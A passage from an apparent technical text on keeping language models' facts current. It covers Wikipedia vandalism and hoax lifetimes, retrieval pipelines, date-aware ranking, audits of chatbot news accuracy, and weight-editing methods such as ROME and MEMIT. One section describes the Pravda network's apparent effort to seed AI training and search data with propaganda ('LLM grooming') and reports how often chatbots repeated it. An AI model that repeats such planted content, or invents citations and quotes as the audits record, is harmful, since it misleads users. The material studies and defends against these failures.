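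The 48-hour limit excludes slow repairs, and there are many of them. xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted about 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia wikis. Editors reverted 55% of them within 48 hours and 70% within 30 days, but 13% stood for more than a year before being reverted. These figures cover every kind of revert, so they overstate how long vandalism lasts. On several small Wiktionaries (dictionaries), over 99% of reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit, which looks more like routine maintenance than slow patrolling.

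Hoaxes, which are articles about made-up people, things or events, show the long tail more clearly. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied the more than 20,000 hoax articles found over Wikipedia's history. According to *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), editors identified 90% within an hour of the article's approval, while about 1% lasted more than a year. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) gives 92% for the first day. By these figures, roughly one in eight of the hoaxes that survived the first day also lasted more than a year. The real tail must be longer, since these counts leave out hoaxes that are still undetected.

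*Hoaxpedia* (2024) notes that hoaxes are hard to detect partly because their writers often follow Wikipedia's style guidelines. Hoaxes that lasted at least a week also got slightly fewer views than comparable real articles, with a median of 3 a day against 3.5.

Patrolling also misses statements that become unreliable without being edited. When a journal retracts a paper, the Wikipedia articles that cite it don't change, so there is no new edit to score. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) studies how long such citations remain before readers see a correction.

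### The moment of copying

A snapshot preserves whatever the source contained at one moment. If someone makes a false edit at noon and an editor reverts it at 1:00, a snapshot taken at 12:30 keeps the error permanently. A system that retrieves the live page can repeat the error for an hour, or a little longer if it keeps a cached copy, and then gets the corrected version.

The number of false edits in a snapshot depends on how many people make and how long they last. If false edits arrive at a steady rate $\lambda$ and survive for an average time $W$, the expected number present at any moment is

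$$N = \lambda W.$$

Suppose a source gets 1,000 false edits a month, of which 990 last 105 minutes and 10 last a year. A snapshot will contain about 2 of the short-lived kind ($990 \times 105 / 43{,}200$, since a 30-day month has 43,200 minutes) and about 120 of the long-lived kind ($10 \times 12$). So the longest-lasting 1% of false edits make up about 98% of those in the snapshot. Live retrieval would be exposed to just as many errors at any moment, but each would disappear when an editor fixed it.

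One defence is for a maintainer to wait before using an edit and drop it if someone reverts it in the meantime. In xcollazo's figures, waiting 48 hours would catch 55% of the edits that editors eventually revert, a week 62% and a month 70%, so most of the benefit comes in the first two days. In the example above, even a one-day delay would remove the 2 short-lived errors but leave nearly all of the 120.

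A maintainer who has a page's full history can filter out reverted edits. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from French Wikipedia, treats a version as a revert if its text is identical to that of one of the 15 versions before it. When comparing texts, it leaves out the revert and the versions in between, so vandalism that editors have repaired does not appear in the text data. This method cannot catch an edit that nobody had reverted when the copy was made, so it is worth checking the source again just before training and removing anything that editors have reverted since.

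Delay also holds back true changes, and some, such as a new prime minister, are too urgent to hold back for a month. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of edits to US politicians' Wikipedia pages and their predicted risk of reversion both increased during the 2024 election. Bad edits may therefore be most common when a model most needs updating. For urgent changes, a better check is to look for the same fact in a second source that did not copy it from the first, such as a government's own website. This is also the main defence against the long-lived errors that delay misses.

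### False pages aimed at chatbots

The open web has no patrollers, and the best-known attempt to exploit this may be the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the network seemed designed to influence AI models rather than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

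The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. The AI Incident Database lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity among the chatbots tested.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence of grooming. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds few trustworthy pages, so the chatbot uses what is there.

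The two audits used different prompts and chatbots, so neither refutes the other. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to push, which makes a high rate more likely, so its rate is a poor guide to how chatbots answer ordinary questions. The later study was small. Retesting a story after an audit has publicized it can also give too low a rate, because fact-checkers may have covered the story by then. In the UTS article's test of two of NewsGuard's stories, ChatGPT and Copilot called them false and linked to fact-checks.

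Neither result shows that the network's articles changed any model's weights, although the Alliance for Securing Democracy describes the articles as entering training data. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page probably found it by searching. Asking the same questions with search turned off would help separate the two explanations, and a maintainer would also learn whether to fix the search or the training data. Both audits tested chatbots that are now old, so the rates may be different today.

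Data voids matter for defence whichever account is right. A blocklist stops known sites but needs constant updating as new addresses appear. A list of approved sources is safer for subjects such as elections and wars, though it will leave out some good local reporting. Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent. A hundred Pravda sites carrying the same article amount to one source, so a system should trace copies to their origin before counting them. If nothing trustworthy is left, the chatbot should tell the user that it found no reliable report.

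## Updating answers by retrieval

With retrieval, a correction can take effect within minutes, and a maintainer can withdraw it just as fast. But every answer then depends on several steps, and a fault in any of them can bring back the old answer.

### Facts in the system prompt

The simplest method is for the operator to write the new facts into the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. This requires no search, and Anthropic used it for its notice about the suspended models. In the system prompts it published for its Claude 4 models in May 2025, Anthropic also told Claude that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election and taken office on January 20, 2025. According to the same prompts, the models' reliable knowledge ended in January 2025, so their training text contained four years of reports about President Biden and very few about Trump's second term. The prompts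 instructed Claude not to mention the election unless it was relevant, since a model may otherwise bring up a prominent fact from its context in answers where it does not belong.

The prompts gave the current date as well. Without it, a model has no way to tell how far behind its knowledge is.

Putting current information in the system prompt works for a handful of facts that many people ask about. Every line is included in every conversation, even when it is irrelevant, and supplies only the fact it states, so a line with the new president's name doesn't give the model the names of the new cabinet. Lines also go out of date. A prompt stating that Keir Starmer is prime minister would have been harmful after July 20, 2026, because it would have contradicted correct search results. Each line should therefore have a start date, as a Wikidata statement does, and a date for rechecking it.

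A longer list of updates needs a way to select the relevant ones. In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) keep the updates as plain text outside the model. For each question, a retriever finds the closest text and the model judges whether it is relevant. If it is, the model answers with the text in its context. If not, it answers from the question alone. The relevance check matters because the retriever returns a text even when no update is relevant, as with a question about the boiling point of water.

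### From question to cited answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant on August 3, 2026 who Britain's prime minister is. The model's training data ends in June, when Starmer was still in office, so the correct answer, Andy Burnham, has to come from a retrieved document.

The model must first decide whether to search. In most current assistants, it either starts its answer or writes a search request, a short piece of structured text that other software uses to run the search. It has only the question, the date and its training to base this decision on. For example, it needs to search for the current prime minister but not for the prime minister in 1940. An operator can also force a search for subjects that change often, such as office-holders, prices and laws.

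The model then writes a search query. The user's words may be useless as a query ("is he still in charge?"), so the model turns them into something like "UK prime minister August 2026". In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) have the model produce three things from the question: the entities it mentions, a version with every time expression removed, and a time window with a start and an end.

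The query goes to an index, a searchable store that someone built in advance. For a company's own documents, the maintainer cuts each document into passages and runs them through an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system embeds the query in the same way and compares the query vector $q$ with each passage vector $d$ by their cosine similarity,

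$$\mathrm{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. With millions of passages, the software uses shortcuts that skip most of the comparisons. Many systems run a keyword search alongside, because embeddings can blur names, product codes and numbers.

Embeddings also distinguish poorly between dates, as Liu and colleagues point out. "Keir Starmer is prime minister" and "Andy Burnham is prime minister" are about equally similar to the question of who is prime minister. So a second program, the re-ranker, takes the best 50 or so passages and scores them again, usually with a model that reads the question and the passage together, which would be far too slow for the whole index. Re-ranking is also a natural place to take account of a passage's date and source.

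The system adds the top few passages to the model's context, and the model writes an answer with links to the pages they came from. In many systems the model generates the links the same way it generates the rest of the text, and nothing ensures that a linked page supports the sentence citing it.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained the retriever and the answering model together. In one version, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ was a weighted average over the top $k$ passages $z$:

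$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z),$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the weight the retriever gives to a passage. Assistants today usually put all the passages into one context instead.

One of their experiments is still among the clearest demonstrations of updating by retrieval. In addition to their 2018 index of Wikipedia, the researchers built one from a December 2016 copy. Without changing the model's weights, they asked it who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between the two dates. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index, but 12% or less when the index and the year did not match.

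In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) used a search engine instead of a fixed index. They wrote 600 questions, some about facts that never change, change slowly or change quickly, and some with a false premise. Their prompt listed the search results with their dates, oldest first, so the newest was closest to the question. The number of results and their order both affected how often the model was right.

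Current assistants mostly search in a loop. The model reads the titles and extracts that come back, opens a few pages, and searches again if something is missing. The question about the prime minister needs one round, but asking which of Burnham's ministers had also served under Starmer needs several, because the model uses the names from one search as queries for the next.

### Ranking by date

Liu and colleagues store each fact with one date, as a subject, a relation, an object and a timestamp. Their ranking rule, from April 2026, first measures how far an entry's date $t$ lies from the question's time window, which runs from $t_s$ to $t_e$:

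$$\Delta = \begin{cases} t_s - t & \text{if } t < t_s \\ t - t_e & \text{if } t > t_e \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It then combines this distance with the similarity:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \,\mathrm{sim} + (1 - \alpha)\, e^{-\Delta/\tau}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly an entry loses value with distance in time (at $\Delta = \tau$, the time part has fallen to 37% of its maximum), and $\alpha$ sets how much similarity counts relative to time.

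One of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows where this goes wrong. Their data has seven entries for the world's richest person, and one of the questions asks who held the title on August 20, 2025. The right answer is Elon Musk, who had held it since June 8, 2024. But that date is 438 days before the question's, while Larry Ellison's entry, for September 10, 2025, is only 21 days after it. Here are the four latest entries, with $\tau$ set to 100 days for illustration:

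| Entry | Date | Days from August 20, 2025 | Time part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard Arnault | April 2, 2024 | 505 | 0.01 |
| Elon Musk | June 8, 2024 | 438 | 0.01 |
| Larry Ellison | September 10, 2025 | 21 | 0.81 |
| Elon Musk | September 11, 2025 | 22 | 0.80 |

At equal similarity, Ellison's entry ranks first. Changing $\tau$ doesn't change the order, because the time part always falls with distance. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the correct Musk entry would need a similarity about 0.8 higher than that of Ellison's entry, on a scale from 0 to 1, to rank above it. Musk's other entry comes a close second. It has the right name, but only because he regained the title a day after losing it.

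The rule suits events. If someone asks what happened to Oracle's share price in the second week of September 2025, the most useful entries are those dated closest to that week. The rule is less suited to lasting states, such as being the richest person, because a single date doesn't record how long the state lasted.

Start and end dates repair this. If a fact held from $b$ to $e$, the distance becomes

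$$\Delta = \max(0,\; b - t_e,\; t_s - e),$$

which is zero whenever the fact's period overlaps the question's window. Musk's period ran from June 8, 2024 to September 10, 2025, so his distance drops from 438 days to 0 and the time part of his score rises to 1. Ellison's stays at 0.81, and Musk now ranks first. The margin is thin, though, and a slightly better match in wording could still put Ellison ahead. For questions about who held a post on a given day, it is safer to drop every entry whose period does not include that day, provided the dates are complete.

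End dates are often not recorded. For a title that only one person holds at a time, the next entry's start date can serve as the previous entry's end date. This doesn't work for a company's board, where a new member's arrival doesn't end anyone else's term, so the end date has to be recorded. Start dates can also be misleading. Musk's first entry is dated January 1, 2024, the first day the dataset covers, so the date probably marks where the records begin rather than when he took the title.

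Liu and colleagues' system, Chronos, retrieves several entries and arranges them in a timeline, with links between successive entries about the same entity. A model given "June 8, 2024: Musk" followed by "September 10, 2025: Ellison" can infer that nothing changed in between. Chronos also prompts the model to fill in earlier events from its weights and to send a follow-up query if something seems to be missing. In their tests with GPT-4o, removing the entity histories lowered the score on questions about several dates by 17 percentage points, roughly twice the drop from removing the dated ranking.

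The timeline can help only if the right entry is among the results passed to it. A system that kept only the top two results in the table would give the model the two September entries and nothing about who held the title in August. Events that the model recalls from its weights have no source, so a maintainer who copies this design should label them.

### How often news answers go wrong

News questions test every stage of a retrieval system, because the right page may be only hours old. The largest audit by public broadcasters is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. Sourcing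 problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). These figures are still the ones in use, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which reports that the EBU held an event in Geneva in July 2026 to press AI companies on the accuracy of their news answers.

The 45% includes answers that were correct but had a bad link. Gemini raised the figure considerably, with problems in 76% of its answers compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. The questions also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use. The assistants were improving, and in the BBC's set of answers the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

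Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 test with much better results. The researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC stories in six regional services. The best systems got about 95% right, and all six together about 88%. Progress must explain part of the difference from the broadcasters' figures, but choosing from a list is also easier than writing an answer. When the chatbots had to answer freely, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points.

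The newest test involving a public broadcaster was smaller, with 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard put them to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the falsehood (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

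Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested even newer claims. Starting in February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, just before they published their article and again afterwards. In August they reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Most involved pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged Ryanair window that several models identified as a photograph.

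Some of the 39 entries on the list cover several models, and Full Fact does not give the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The list does show a change over time, with 33 entries from before the fact checks appeared and six from after. Other coverage may have come out in the same days and contributed to the change, but some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles.

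OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from what most people see, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and said Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But the fact checks were online by then, so the retest does not show what Gemini would have answered on the first day.

### Answers without a search

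The simplest failure is that the model does not search at all. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture was probably of this kind, and the broadcasters collected other examples. At the end of May 2025, Gemini told a Dutch broadcaster, without citing a source, that the pope was Francis, who had died in April. When a Portuguese broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might have got it from science fiction films. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

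When an answer is outdated, the operator should first check the logs to see whether the model searched, because a better index will not help a model that never queries it. Outsiders can only guess from the missing links that no search took place.

A search tool can also make a model too ready to answer. NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024. A year later, after gaining live web search, they declined none and repeated false claims in 35% of their answers.

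A mistake in the question can also lead to a bad search query. Stanford HAI changed one detail in some of its American questions, such as who had said something. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions but between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but answered 70% correctly, because its searches often turned up the correct facts anyway. These results are compatible with the chatbots' good results in NPR's test, since a well-known propaganda story has usually attracted fact checks that a search can find, whereas nobody has written a page correcting a detail that a researcher has just changed.

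### Old pages and wrong pages

The Stanford researchers also sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8%, the system had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had answered from a page on the same subject that gave different facts. When it had the right page, the answer was almost always right. One question, based on a BBC Hindi article, was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The article gave 7%, but the model found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. Accuracy was 79% for Hindi and at least 89% for every other region.

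Search tools cannot open some pages for legal reasons. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not cite it once. A maintainer should find out which important sources the search tool cannot open, since the model may substitute other sources with no indication in the answer.

Outdated pages are a particular danger because they were once correct and still look trustworthy. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the HoH benchmark to measure how much such pages harm a model's answers. The researchers compared versions of the same text to find facts that had changed, wrote questions about those facts, and gave models both outdated and current passages. The outdated passages lowered accuracy, and models sometimes gave the old answer even though the current one was also in their input.

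The broadcasters found the same problem in finished products. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, it described the 2024 vote and missed the one held a month before the question. Of the answers about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar, 47% had significant problems, and Finland's broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combine articles published at different times. Newer systems still make some of these mistakes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

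A maintainer who controls the index should include each passage's date when adding it to the context. When a new version of a document arrives, they should remove the old one from the index or label it with what replaced it. On the open web, the best available step is to ask for the date of every source and prefer a page that gives the current state over one that reports a single day's news.

Models check claims much more accurately when they are given better material. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes work in which researchers gave models selected evidence for each claim. The best set-up reached a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.90, up from 0.27 without the evidence. That is close to an upper limit on what better retrieval could achieve, because somebody had already found the right evidence.

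### When memory and document disagree

A model with the right page in its context can still give the outdated answer stored in its weights. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died on April 21, 2025. Gemini treated Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page that showed it had happened. Grok first attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article about the quotation, Grok dropped it but said that Mamdani was not the mayor. The article seems to have corrected Grok's answer about the quotation but not its outdated information about who was mayor.

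The opposite error, trusting a false passage over a correct answer the model already knew, is at least as serious. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and supplied passages in which they had altered the answer. Models that had known the right answer adopted the false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered figure was wildly wrong, and more often when they had been unsure of their own answer. Models are therefore most likely to accept small, plausible errors, whether these are typing mistakes or were planted deliberately.

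So no blanket instruction to trust the document, or to trust memory, will be right. For facts that change, a reliable document from after the cutoff should normally win. A disagreement about something that should not have changed, such as the result of an old Olympic final, is a reason to open a second source. The system can only tell these cases apart if it knows the document's date and the model's cutoff, so both belong in the context. (Good sources that disagree with each other are a separate problem.)

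### Links that do not support the claim

A link makes an answer look checked even when the source doesn't support it. In the EBU and BBC audit, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot. ChatGPT said that Francis was pope and cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, the broadcaster whose material it had been told to use. Gemini treated a satirical radio programme as a news source for a claim about Elon Musk, and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper. An earlier Tow Center comparison of eight AI search engines, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, found that all of them were bad at citing news.

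Direct quotes can also be wrong. Of the 1,053 answers that contained them, 12% had significant problems with the quotes. Perplexity's account of a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included two quotes that the BBC could not find anywhere and a third that differed from the original.

Quotes are the easiest part to check, because a program can search the cited page for the exact words and remove any quote it doesn't find. Paraphrased claims need a model that compares each sentence with the passage it cites, as ProVe does for Wikidata references. This check can be wrong, but it would catch a link to the wrong article. A claim that matches an outdated page would still pass, so the page's date may also need checking.

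### Delay, tokens and fees

Retrieval adds to the cost of every question. When Anthropic added web search to its developer service in May 2025, it charged $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, on top of the usual price for tokens. If a search adds ten passages of 400 tokens each and the model costs $3 per million input tokens, the passages cost 1.2 cents, bringing the total to 2.2 cents. At the same token price, a 150-token note in the system prompt costs less than a twentieth of a cent per question.

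A loop costs much more. Four searches and five full pages of 5,000 tokens each come to about 11.5 cents if the model reads each page only once. In practice, each new round sends the earlier pages through the model again, although providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed. Running a private index avoids the search fee but adds the cost of embedding the documents, storing the vectors and repeating the work whenever a document changes.

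The rounds also take time, because each one has to wait for the previous one to finish. If a search takes half a second and the model needs two seconds to read the results and write the next query, three rounds add seven and a half seconds before the answer begins. That delay is acceptable for a legal question but irritating in a voice assistant. It also gives operators a reason to make their models search less, and some of the skipped searches are for questions like the one about the pope, where the model is confident but out of date.

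## Updating facts by editing the weights

Once a maintainer has edited a model's weights to change the stored name of the pope, every later conversation can use the new name without the extra tokens or delay of a search. Changing only that answer is hard because the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Editing also requires access to the weights, which most customers of closed commercial models don't have. Researchers have tested most of the methods on open models with eight billion weights or fewer.

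### A layer as a lookup table

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019). It carries a vector for each token, called the hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, the feed-forward block, works on one token at a time. Apart from a rescaling step, it computes

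$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, h), \qquad m = W k,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state entering the block, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W$ are matrices of weights, $\sigma$ is a simple function that suppresses negative numbers, and $m$ is the vector that the block adds to the hidden state.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats $W$ as a lookup table. The key is the vector $k$, which identifies a subject such as the Space Needle, and the value is the vector $m$, which encodes what the model knows about that subject, such as its city. All the pairs share the same numbers in $W$ instead of having separate rows as in a database table, so changing one pair can disturb others.

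Their evidence came from causal tracing, a way of finding which hidden states a fact depends on. It takes three runs of the model:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every hidden state.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
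3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. If the probability recovers, that state carried information the answer needed.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The researchers then restored the output of ten neighbouring feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject's name. At the best position, in the middle layers, this recovered 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. They concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks look up a subject's properties as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. Not every fact fits this account; for "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" was enough to bring up the manufacturer.

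Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits to GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, did not work better in layers where the tracing effect was stronger, though it seems natural to edit a fact where tracing finds it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J had learned and edited each one at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative.

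The 94.7% may be due in large part to poor results in the last layer, since edits in every other layer scored above 96% on average. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because the hidden state is the sum of contributions from all of them. Tracing may still correctly show where information flows, but it doesn't show which layer is best to edit. A maintainer should choose a layer by testing edits in different layers.

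### ROME: changing one fact

Meng and colleagues based their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on this account. Suppose a maintainer wants the model to complete "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is" with "Andy Burnham".

The program first finds the key. It runs "United Kingdom" through the model 50 times, each time after a short random text, and averages the values of $k$ at the last token of the name. It then finds a value that will produce the new answer. Starting from the block's current output, it adjusts a vector step by step until replacing the output with that vector makes "Andy Burnham" likely. A second term in the calculation penalises changes to how the model completes "United Kingdom is a", so that the model still treats the United Kingdom as a country. The program has not yet changed the weights.

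The last step changes $W$ so that the key $k$ gives the new value $v$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the table and the columns of $V$ their values. The new matrix $W'$ should keep the old pairs as nearly intact as possible:

$$\min_{W'} \lVert W'K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v.$$

ROME assumes that the original $W$ was already the best fit to the old pairs, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. With the constraint added, the best fit satisfies

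$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top,$$

where $\Lambda$ is an unknown vector (a Lagrange multiplier) that enforces the constraint. Write $C = KK^\top$, which records how strongly the old keys point in each direction. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k^\top$, and therefore $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top$. Putting this into $W'k = v$ gives $\Lambda = (v - Wk)/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$. The result is

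$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The term $v - Wk$ is the difference between the value the maintainer wants and the one the table gives now. The rest of the formula determines which other keys the change affects. Nobody has a list of a real model's keys, so the program estimates $C$ by running a large sample of Wikipedia text through the model.

A table with two-number keys shows how this works. Take

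$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \quad k = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Before the edit, every key returns itself. Three old keys, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, would produce exactly this $C$. The gap is $v - Wk = (-1, 1)$. Since $C^{-1}k = (\tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = \tfrac23$, the second factor is $(1, -\tfrac12)$, and

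$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, so the new fact is stored. The key $(1,2)$ still returns $(1,2)$, because its dot product with $(1, -\tfrac12)$ is zero. But $(0,1)$, which used to return itself, now returns $(0.5, 0.5)$, an unintended change.

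ROME uses $C$ to keep such damage small overall. An edit that ignored $C$ would leave the value of $(0,1)$ unchanged but move the value of $(1,1)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$. ROME moves both values, each by half that distance, which halves the total squared error on the two keys.

In tests on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model preferred the new answer in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. (High scores of this kind can overstate what an edit achieved.)

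ROME edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits because their subjects, and therefore their keys, differ. Likewise, an edit under "United Kingdom" does not change the model's answer when it is asked what office Andy Burnham holds. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and it edits only one fact at a time.

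### MEMIT: many facts at once

Their follow-up, MEMIT, inserts a whole batch together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main difference. ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT treats the new pairs as further data to fit, alongside the old ones. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $V_1$ their intended values, the change to one layer is

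$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top \left(C + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1},$$

as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) writes it out. Because MEMIT compromises, it may store a new fact only partly. In the two-number example, the formula moves the value of $(1,0)$ just 40% of the way, to $(0.6, 0.4)$, because $C$ includes the old entry for the same key. Giving the new pair 100 times the weight would move it 98.5% of the way, at the cost of more disturbance elsewhere.

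MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, so that no single matrix has to change much. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that MEMIT handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. Mixing different kinds of fact in a batch neither helped nor hurt. Some relations were harder to edit without affecting other subjects, and a fact and its reverse still had to be added separately.

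In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), MEMIT edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, with $C$ estimated from 100,000 text samples. Making 10,000 edits took about nine hours, or roughly three seconds each.

### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen keys

ROME and MEMIT only try to limit the damage to old keys. AlphaEdit, from 2025, tries to rule it out for the keys that matter most. It projects the change, meaning that it removes any part that would act on a protected key. In the example, protecting $(0,1)$ leaves only changes to the first column of $W$. If the new fact still has to fit exactly, the result is

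$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $(1,0)$ returns $(0,1)$ as intended, and $(0,1)$ returns itself again. But the edit changes the output for other keys, including $(1,2)$, which ROME left untouched and which now returns $(0,3)$. Protecting $(1,1)$ as well would make the edit impossible, because every two-number key is a combination of $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$.

Real layers have the same problem on a larger scale. Although a key in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 numbers, the keys from a large sample of ordinary text point at least slightly in practically every direction. A change that avoided all of them would be almost no change. AlphaEdit therefore sets a threshold, protecting the directions in which the sampled keys are strong and treating the rest as free to change.

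With the default threshold, AlphaEdit's projection protects very little. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that only a few dozen directions in a layer of Llama 3 8B exceeded the threshold. When they switched the projection off, AlphaEdit's scores hardly changed. When they lowered the threshold to protect more directions, unrelated facts survived better but the edits took hold less often, because the protected directions also carried information needed for the new facts. Most of AlphaEdit's stability came from a separate penalty on the size of each change.

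Their own method, FisherEdit, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight and applies that penalty more heavily to changes in the sensitive ones. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the score on unrelated facts was 75.7%, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit, and edit success was almost the same. The gain is modest, but it fits their explanation.

### Keeping edits in a separate memory

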